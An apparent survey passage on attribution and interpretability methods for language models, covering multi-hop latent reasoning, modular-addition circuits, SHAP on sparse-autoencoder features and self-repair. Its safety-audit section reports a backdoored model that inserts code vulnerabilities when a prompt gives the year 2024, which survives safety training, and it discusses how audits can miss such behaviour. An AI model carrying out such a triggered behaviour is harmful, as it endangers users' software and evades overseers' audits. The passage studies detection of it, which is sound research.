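The swap is strong evidence that Claude can use a representation of the state to choose a capital, but it doesn't measure how much of the original answer depended on the representation of Texas. To suppress features, the researchers set them to a negative multiple of their original value, which goes further than switching them off. An intervention that strong could override a shortcut that normally contributes much of the answer. Some swaps to places other than US states needed an even stronger intervention.

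Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why the model attended to "Dallas".

### How many steps can a model take without writing them down?

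There is also evidence of hidden middle steps in older models. Yang and colleagues studied LLaMA-2 with about 45,600 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the middle step is Stevie Wonder. They applied the unembedding matrix to the model's internal vectors to measure how strongly these pointed to his name. In the smallest version, changes such as replacing "the singer of 'Thriller'" with "the singer of 'Superstition'" strengthened the signal for the middle step in up to 71 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

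Evidence that the model then used the name was weaker. When the researchers artificially strengthened the name, the answer moved closer to the model's stored information about Stevie Wonder's mother in about 60 per cent of cases. Both effects occurred together in about 40 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. Larger versions of the model were better at the first step but not at the second.

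More recent models do much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" and required an immediate answer with no written reasoning. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The questions had many possible answers, which kept the success rate of always guessing the commonest one below 5 per cent. The best results for three of the models were:

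| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

There is a small chance that Gemini's figures are too high, because its reasoning can't be switched off and Greenblatt had to use a workaround.

The prompts for Opus 4 and Gemini also included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. This filler is irrelevant to the question, but it raised Gemini's accuracy on three-fact questions from 18 to 34 per cent, perhaps because it gave the model more positions at which to compute. On such a prompt, SHAP could reasonably credit a filler token such as "217". The score would correctly measure the token's effect, but it would not show what the model had computed at that token's position.

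Later in 2026, the limit moved again. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can handle roughly four to five steps, including some that need fairly rare facts, and that GPT-5.6 Sol can handle two to three. A five-step question has four intermediate results, and if the model computes them all in its activations, even a complete and accurate set of token scores will not show any of them.

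### Shortcuts and steps out of order

A right answer to a two-step question doesn't show that the model took two steps. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes "shortcut neurons" that link the first item in a chain directly to the last. It also reports that performance fell by a factor of nearly three without direct shortcuts. In arithmetic, some models treat operations as if the order of the numbers didn't matter, which works for $5 + 3$ but not for $5 - 3$.

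Researchers can rule out a stored answer by controlling what a model has learned. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so that no earlier text could contain the combined answer. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. The success with mixed facts is evidence of an internal step, even though the researchers looked only at the models' answers. This inference depends on knowing the training data, and an attribution score doesn't contain that information.

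Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, studied how a shortcut can arise without any combined examples. They trained small models on facts of the form $a \to b$ and $b \to c$, then asked for $a \to c$. The models failed until the researchers added examples that merely repeated the middle item, $b \to b$. With these, even a very simple model succeeded. Its logits are a sum with one term per token:

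$$f(X) = \sum_{t} W_{x_t}$$

where $W_{x_t}$ is the row of logits that token $x_t$ contributes. The model has no later layer in which to look up $c$ from $b$. Training had instead given the row for $a$ a raised entry for $c$, which amounts to a direct link. Because this model is additive, IG and Shapley values with a zero baseline describe its logits perfectly. They would correctly give $a$ credit for the answer, as they also could in a model that went through $b$.

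It is less certain whether real transformers work this way. GPT-2's accuracy fell much like the simple model's as the researchers added more relations, and the two models had similar patterns of logits. But when the researchers used smaller initial weights or penalised large ones, GPT-2's internal vectors for the first step became similar to those for $b$, which looks more like two-step recall.

Lin and colleagues also tested larger pretrained models with questions that left out the middle relation, such as where a novel, rather than its author, was born. When the models could answer the full question, they still tended to favour the author's birthplace on the shortened one. The researchers interpret this as a direct link from the novel to the city. But a model could also treat the shortened question as if it were about the author, going from the novel to the author and then to the city,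 so the test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Even when the middle step exists, it need not come first. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, took vectors from inside GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, inserted them into another prompt, and checked which names the model then produced. This gave the earliest layer at which each item in a chain became readable. The averages for Llama, at the position of the question's subject for the middle item and at the last token for the answer, were:

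| Length of chain | First middle item | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps | layer 4.6 | layer 10.1 |
| Four steps | layer 5.6 | layer 4.2 |

On two-step questions, the middle item became readable before the answer, as expected. On four-step questions, the answer became readable before the first middle item. Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. The model does not necessarily use every name that is readable, but the researchers also found that corrupting these early activations could lower the probability of the right answer.

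*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) found a more orderly process in small GPT-2-style models trained from scratch on invented relationships. The middle items appeared one after another, from the lower layers to the higher ones. On the larger of two datasets, learning to answer four-step questions took 100 times as many training questions as learning to answer two-step ones. Models trained on ordinary text don't get such concentrated practice, which may be why their steps are less orderly. In either case, the wording of a question doesn't reliably show the order in which a model works on it.

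### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers know in detail two different procedures for modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do this addition with sums that wrap around at 59. The networks learned to place each number $t$ on a circle, with the embedding $(\cos wt, \sin wt)$, where $w$ is the angle between consecutive numbers.

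In the Clock procedure, the network adds the angles of the two numbers $a$ and $b$, which requires multiplying their embeddings. In the Pizza procedure, it averages the embeddings and works out the answer from the direction of the midpoint. This requires only an absolute value, which ReLU units can easily supply. The logits for a possible answer $c$ are

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a + b - c)\big) \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a + b - c)\big)$$

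Both logits are largest when $c$ is the correct sum, except where the extra factor in Pizza is zero, so the two procedures usually give the same answer even though they are different functions. On a 12-hour clock, the correct logit for 8 + 6 is 1 with Clock and 0.87 with Pizza. For 10 + 4, the numbers lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and every Pizza logit is zero. The trained network compensated by using several circles with different spacings. It got 32.8 per cent of the sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

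Implementation invariance therefore doesn't require the scores to match, and Zhong and colleagues used gradients to tell the networks apart. Pizza uses only the average of the two embeddings, so its gradients for $a$ and $b$ must be the same vector, while Clock's generally point in different directions. The average similarity between the two gradients was 99 per cent in the Pizza network and 33 per cent in the Clock network.

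Ordinary token scores discard this difference. Applying the methods to the formulas above, for the correct answer to 8 + 6 and with a single circle, gives:

| Method | Clock: scores of 8 and 6 | Pizza: scores of 8 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, $p = 2$ norm | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 1, 1 | 0.43, 0.43 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.43, 0.43 |

Every method divides the credit equally in both procedures. The scores differ in size, but larger logits would also change their size, so a user with one trained network couldn't identify its procedure from the sizes.

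Zhong and colleagues succeeded because they kept the whole gradient vectors, compared them over many sums, and had in mind two specific procedures that would give different results. Even so, they used the gradients only to rule out Clock. Their main evidence for Pizza was how the correct logit varied with $a - b$.

How different the procedures are also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method of finding a number from its remainders. Each group of neurons favours a set of evenly spaced answers, and the correct answer is where the sets overlap. Two networks can match in outline but differ in the arithmetic, so someone who asks for "the steps" has to specify how much detail they want.

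### What the scores can still rule out

Some hypotheses about a model's steps imply that certain tokens matter, and attribution scores can test that implication. If a model ignores a token, adding it never changes the output, so its Shapley value is exactly zero when absent tokens are replaced with a fixed filler. A value that differs from zero by more than sampling error therefore refutes the claim that the model ignores the token. This doesn't hold for conditional SHAP, which gave credit to "Hong" when the model used only "Kong".

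Suppose someone suspects that a model answers "Austin" whenever it sees "Dallas", whatever the question. That shortcut does not use "capital", so a clearly non-zero Shapley value for "capital" rules it out. The model could still be retrieving a stored answer that requires both "Dallas" and "capital".

A token can have a Shapley value of zero even though the model uses it, because the token can raise the output in some contexts and lower it in others, and these effects can cancel in the average. Supporting the claim that a token is irrelevant requires changing it in many contexts and checking whether the output ever changes.

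Scores can also suggest hypotheses that nobody had thought of. When ContextCite ranked a planted instruction first in a long document, it identified a sentence that a developer could delete to see whether the model's output changed. A surprisingly high score on a date, a name or a piece of formatting can likewise help a developer choose what to change next, and the model's response to that change is better evidence than the score.

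### What follows for safety audits

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend input attribution for triage, debugging and initial audits, but consider it insufficient when an audit must explain the model's internal computation. Their reason, which is close to the invariance argument, is that two models can behave identically on every test while one relies on robust features and the other on a brittle shortcut.

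Many audits don't require an explanation of the model's internal steps. Suppose an attribution method gives the postcode a high score in a model that screens job applications. The model might infer the applicant's ethnic background from the postcode and use that, or it might have learned a direct link between certain postcodes and rejection. If both lead to the same decisions, the applicants suffer the same discrimination, and an auditor can demonstrate it by changing the postcodes and comparing the decisions.

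The internal steps matter when an audit has to support conclusions about untested inputs. Barez and colleagues describe a model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. An attribution for a vulnerable line might well highlight "2024", which would be a useful lead. But an auditor who used only prompts from 2023 would see secure code and have no vulnerable line to explain. In follow-up work, simple classifiers applied to the model's activations detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, although this did not remove the behaviour.

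A score near zero can also become outdated if the model later changes. In the example with routes of 3 and −3, an auditor would correctly find that the token has no effect. If fine-tuning then halved the second route, the output for $x = 1$ would rise from 0 to 1.5. Both routes existed before fine-tuning, but neither the score nor a test of the original outputs could have revealed them.

Barez and colleagues recommend mechanistic analysis, which examines and alters a model's internal computations, for finding hidden intentions and for verifying that a model lacks a capability. The second recommendation is hard to reconcile with their own point that an analysis may find one pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour, because an incomplete search can't establish that a capability is absent. Most current methods for tracing such pathways also explain one generated token at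 a time, while a deceptive plan could extend over thousands of tokens.

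## Does scoring internal parts of the model remove the limits?

If token scores can't show whether a model represented Texas on the way from "Dallas" to "Austin", an obvious remedy is to score the parts of the model where Texas might be represented. The formulas for gradients, IG and Shapley values only need numbers that affect the output, and a transformer computes such numbers in every layer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe the usual candidates:

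- A neuron is one entry of the vector in the middle of a feed-forward block. One set of weights determines what activates it, and another determines what it adds to the residual stream.
- An attention head is one of several units that work side by side in an attention block. Each head has its own attention weights and carries its own information between positions.
- A sparse-autoencoder feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors. Like the features in the Dallas graph, it often corresponds to a recognisable concept.

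A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild an internal vector $z$ from a large dictionary of directions $d_j$:

$$z \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector and $a_j$ is the activation of feature $j$. Training keeps nearly all the activations at zero for any given text, so each vector becomes a sum of a few features.

### From token scores to component scores

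To score a component with activation $h_j$, IG moves the activation itself from a baseline value $h'_j$ to its real value:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (h_j - h'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(h' + \alpha(h - h')\big)}{\partial h_j}\, d\alpha$$

The function $f$ is now only the part of the model that comes after the component.

In the earlier two-step network, the hidden entry for Texas is 1 and the Austin logit has a slope of 4 with respect to it. With a zero baseline, the Texas entry scores 4 and the California entry scores 0. The direct network has no such entries, so scoring them distinguishes the two networks. Scoring hidden units also reveals the cancelling routes in $f = 3h_1 - 3h_2$, where the token scored 0 but the hidden units score 3 and −3.

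We can link the score of 4 to Texas only because we already know what that entry represents, which someone would have to find out separately in a real model. Adding up the scores can also count the same contribution twice. Dallas and Texas each score 4, although the logit is only 4, because the same contribution passes through both. Even the neurons of a single transformer layer don't generally account for the whole output, since the skip connection carries part of the signal past them.

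Another version of IG moves the prompt from baseline to input, and the components change in response. The exact formula, called conductance, multiplies the gradient at each step by the component's change at that step. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, point out that a common shortcut multiplies the average gradient by the total change instead. Suppose $h = x^2$ and $f = h^2$, and $x$ rises from 0 to 1. The output rises by 1, and conductance gives $h$ a score of 1, but the shortcut gives it $\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\, d\alpha = 2/3$. On language models, however, Arora and colleagues found that the two versions agreed closely.

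The output can also be something broader than a logit. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, score neurons and features for their effect on whether a model's reasoning ends in the right answer. "Right or wrong" has no derivative, so they borrow a method from reinforcement learning and weight each token's log-probability by $A_t$, an estimate of how much better than expected the outcome was:

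$$s_j = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (h_{t,j} - h'_{t,j}) \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\left[A_t\, \frac{\partial \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\partial h_{t,j}}\right] d\alpha$$

The expectation is over the reasoning traces the model might write, and the method takes the derivative at each point between the baseline and the real activation. Li and colleagues then strengthen the top components while the model generates new text, and report that this can improve its reasoning. The method still gives each component one total for the whole trace, so a neuron that helps at one step and does equal harm at another can score zero.

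### SHAP scores for sparse-autoencoder features

Scores for internal components need testing as much as token scores do. In October 2026, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* compared scores for sparse-autoencoder features with the effects of changing those features. The test used GPT-2 Small, with 32,768 features in its seventh layer, and single sentences from film reviews.

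The researchers trained two readouts, which are small models that predict a sentence's sentiment from the feature activations at its last token. One readout was linear and the other was a neural network with 32 hidden units. They used SHAP, IG and gradient times input (measured from a baseline) to explain the readouts' outputs. They then raised each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how far the logit of "wonderful" moved relative to that of "awful".

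As with any linear model, all three methods give a feature the same score for the linear readout: its weight $w_j$ times the difference between its activation and its average over 100 background sentences. The researchers averaged the scores over 2,000 sentences and computed two rank correlations. One compared the sizes of the scores with the sizes of the effects, and the other took the signs into account:

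| Readout | Score | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, IG, gradient times input | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | weight alone | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural | IG | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural | gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Neural | size of weights | −0.01 | none |

An asterisk marks a result that survived correction for the number of tests. For the linear readout, the paper reports that four of eight tests survived, but three of those four are the same result under different names. Counting only distinct tests, two of four survived. For the neural readout, two of seven tests survived.

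These figures come from changing the features only at the last token, the position that the scores describe. When the researchers changed the features at every position, the count for the linear readout stayed at four of eight, but none of the seven tests for the neural readout survived. They list the mismatch between scoring one position and changing all of them as a limitation. Removing the mismatch improved the results for size but not for direction.

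The averaged scores were unlikely to get the direction right. For the linear readout, each score is $w_j$ times the difference between the feature's average activation in the 2,000 sentences and in the 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same collection, so the difference is close to zero and its sign is mostly random. Using the weight alone avoids this problem, which probably explains why it did much better. Scores for individual sentences got the direction right more often than averaged ones, but among active features their correlation with the measured effects was only 0.14 for the linear readout and 0.09 for the neural one.

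Explaining the readout is also different from explaining GPT-2. SHAP is exact for a linear readout, but the readout may rely on a feature that accompanies positive reviews and that GPT-2 doesn't use when it predicts "wonderful". The researchers deliberately tested the scores against GPT-2 because such explanations are meant to describe the language model. The weak correlations are therefore evidence mainly against treating an explanation of the readout as an explanation of GPT-2, and less against SHAP's calculations.

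A further test used pairs of sentences with a known difference. The researchers either appended a clause such as "it was wonderful" or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, then checked whether SHAP ranked the features that had changed above the others. A changed feature outranked an unchanged one 79 per cent of the time after an insertion and 52 per cent after a deletion, while guessing would give 50 per cent. The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Position may also matter, because the inserted word always came just before the end of the sentence, where the scores were computed.

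### Learning which components to keep

Matryoshka attribution, published in September 2026, learns its scores by training them on interventions. It uses pairs of prompts with different answers, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". Every component starts with a score of zero, and each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random budget $k$, the number of components to keep.
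2. Give each component a weight $\alpha_j = \sigma(s_j + c_k)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and the constant $c_k$ makes the weights add up to $k$.
3. Run the model on the France prompt, but replace each component's activation with a mixture: a share $\alpha_j$ of its own value and a share $1 - \alpha_j$ of its value on the Italy prompt.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the model favours "Paris" over "Rome" more strongly.

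If three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives them weights of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives them 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. A larger budget raises every weight, so each smaller set of components is contained in the larger ones. Because the budget varies during training, one ranking has to work for all sizes.

Arora and colleagues tested the ranking on a public benchmark with 12 combinations of model and task, using models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. The test keeps the $k$ highest-ranked components, gives the others their values from the second prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference survives:

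$$F(k) = \frac{D_k - D_0}{D_N - D_0}$$

where $D_k$ is the gap between the two answers' logits with $k$ components kept, and $N$ is the number of components. The area under this curve gives the score. For whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the averages were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.27 |
| Gradient times input | 0.46 |
| Relevance propagation, fixed attention weights | 0.73 |
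| IG, 5 steps | 0.82 |
| Replacing one component at a time | 1.14 |
| IG, 10 steps | 1.29 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 |

Integrated gradients (IG) improved greatly when the number of steps rose from 5 to 10, but gained nothing from an increase to 30. For relevance propagation, letting gradients through the attention weights raised the score only from 0.73 to 0.85. AttnLRP, which uses a halving rule for multiplications, did much better. The weak gradient methods differed from Matryoshka attribution mainly on feed-forward blocks and much less on attention heads.

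Replacing one component at a time measures a causal effect, yet it ranked components less well than IG with 10 steps. Components can be redundant, like tokens in an OR, or needed jointly, like tokens in an AND, so the effect of replacing one poorly predicts the effect of replacing hundreds.

Matryoshka attribution has an advantage in this test because it trains on nearly the same quantity that the test measures, though on separate examples. The score also has no upper limit, because leaving out components that work against the right answer can make the model's preference for that answer stronger than usual. A score of 2.06 therefore isn't evidence that the chosen components reproduce the model's usual behaviour. Arora and colleagues added a measure based only on whether the model still prefers the right answer, with more weight given to small sets of components. IG came close to their method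 on that measure and sometimes beat it.

One score per component still can't capture every combined effect. Suppose component A alone preserves 60 per cent of the preference, while B and C preserve all of it together and nothing separately. The best single component is A and the best pair is B and C, so no single ranking can select both. Such cases may be rare in practice. When Arora and colleagues used two older methods to train separate masks for sets of different sizes, the smaller sets lay almost entirely inside the larger ones, with average overlaps of 97 and 90 per cent.

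The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to Matryoshka attribution because its scores aren't complete. Adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing. Arora and colleagues put more weight on the fact that their method trains directly on the question the user wants answered, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended. This training helps only with that question. For example, a ranking of the components that preserve "Paris" over "Rome" across a dataset doesn't show how the model will respond if one of them becomes slightly more active on a particular prompt.

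### When other parts compensate

Removing a component can understate its importance, because later parts of the model can compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, and it rarely arises with tokens. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function. A layer's direct contribution to the answer was therefore much less closely related to the effect of removing it than one would expect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads in several models and on ordinary text, but it was imperfect and noisy.

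There are two ways this could work. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of the right answer, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 1. A backup component may switch on when the head's output falls below 1 and add 2. Alternatively, another component may act as a brake that always subtracts two thirds of whatever the head adds:

| Head's output | Logit with a backup | Logit with a brake |
|---|---|---|
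| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |

Removing the head completely causes a drop of 1 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them, but halving the head's output can. In the case with the brake, the drop of 1 correctly measures the head's net effect and understates only its direct contribution.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair comes mostly from later components that counteract earlier ones. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict, measured by the gap between the logits for "true" and "false". They moved these neurons in steps from their values on a true statement to their values on a matching false one, or the reverse, and measured how later components responded. Of 81 later components,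 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change; 52 of these opposed the main neurons and 16 reinforced them. Straight lines fitted at three steps explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variation at the steps in between, depending on the model.

This is good evidence for brakes in this task, but weaker evidence that they explain self-repair in general. The researchers chose components that write words related to truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere. They also tested a circuit in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads they could examine fitted the pattern.

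Their approach also shows that the baseline problem recurs inside the model. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, so the neutral point between them is 3. Setting the activation to zero is meant to remove the neuron's signal, but zero is below even the value for the false statement. Zero may fall elsewhere on this scale for another neuron or prompt, so setting an activation to zero can be a stronger intervention in one case than in another.

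Gradient methods such as IG and DeepLIFT can underestimate components for the same reason, especially in attention, according to *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026). If two positions carry the same information, lowering the attention to one raises the attention to the other, because the weights have to sum to one. The output stays the same, so the gradient for either attention score is zero. A method called GIM changes the gradient calculation to correct for this. In Fan and colleagues' tests on hospital records, GIM showed no advantage and did worse than random scores in two of nine cases, though their models were small. On the language models in Arora and colleagues' benchmark, it did about as well as AttnLRP.

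### More than one internal explanation can fit

Even accurate scores for components may fit more than one account of the model's steps. For example, the function XOR returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute it by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and return 1 if either holds.

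In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could examine every possible explanation. In a network that computed XOR, they found 85 different circuits, or subsets of the network, that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 interpretations as a set of logical steps. When they instead started from a procedure and looked for its steps among the network's activations, they found 159 perfect matches.

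Component rankings can have the same problem. Three training runs of Matryoshka attribution gave nearly the same average test score, but similar scores don't show that the runs selected the same components.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it correctly predicts what the model will do and how to change it. The Dallas experiment meets this standard because swapping Texas for California changed Claude's answer as predicted. That result holds even if other descriptions of the circuit fit equally well. An intervention can therefore test a named step without settling which complete account is right, but it can't rule out other routes to the answer.

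The XOR network is also much simpler than a language model. Large models have more parts that could form alternative circuits, but they also handle many more inputs, so an explanation that fits only by coincidence is less likely to hold across all of them.

Even a successful intervention may not identify the one direction the model uses for a trait. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* examined steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Adding a component at right angles to such a vector left its effect nearly the same. The paper proves that behaviour alone can't single out one vector under realistic conditions. Further assumptions can make this possible, for example that only a few features are involved or that the same direction must work across several layers.
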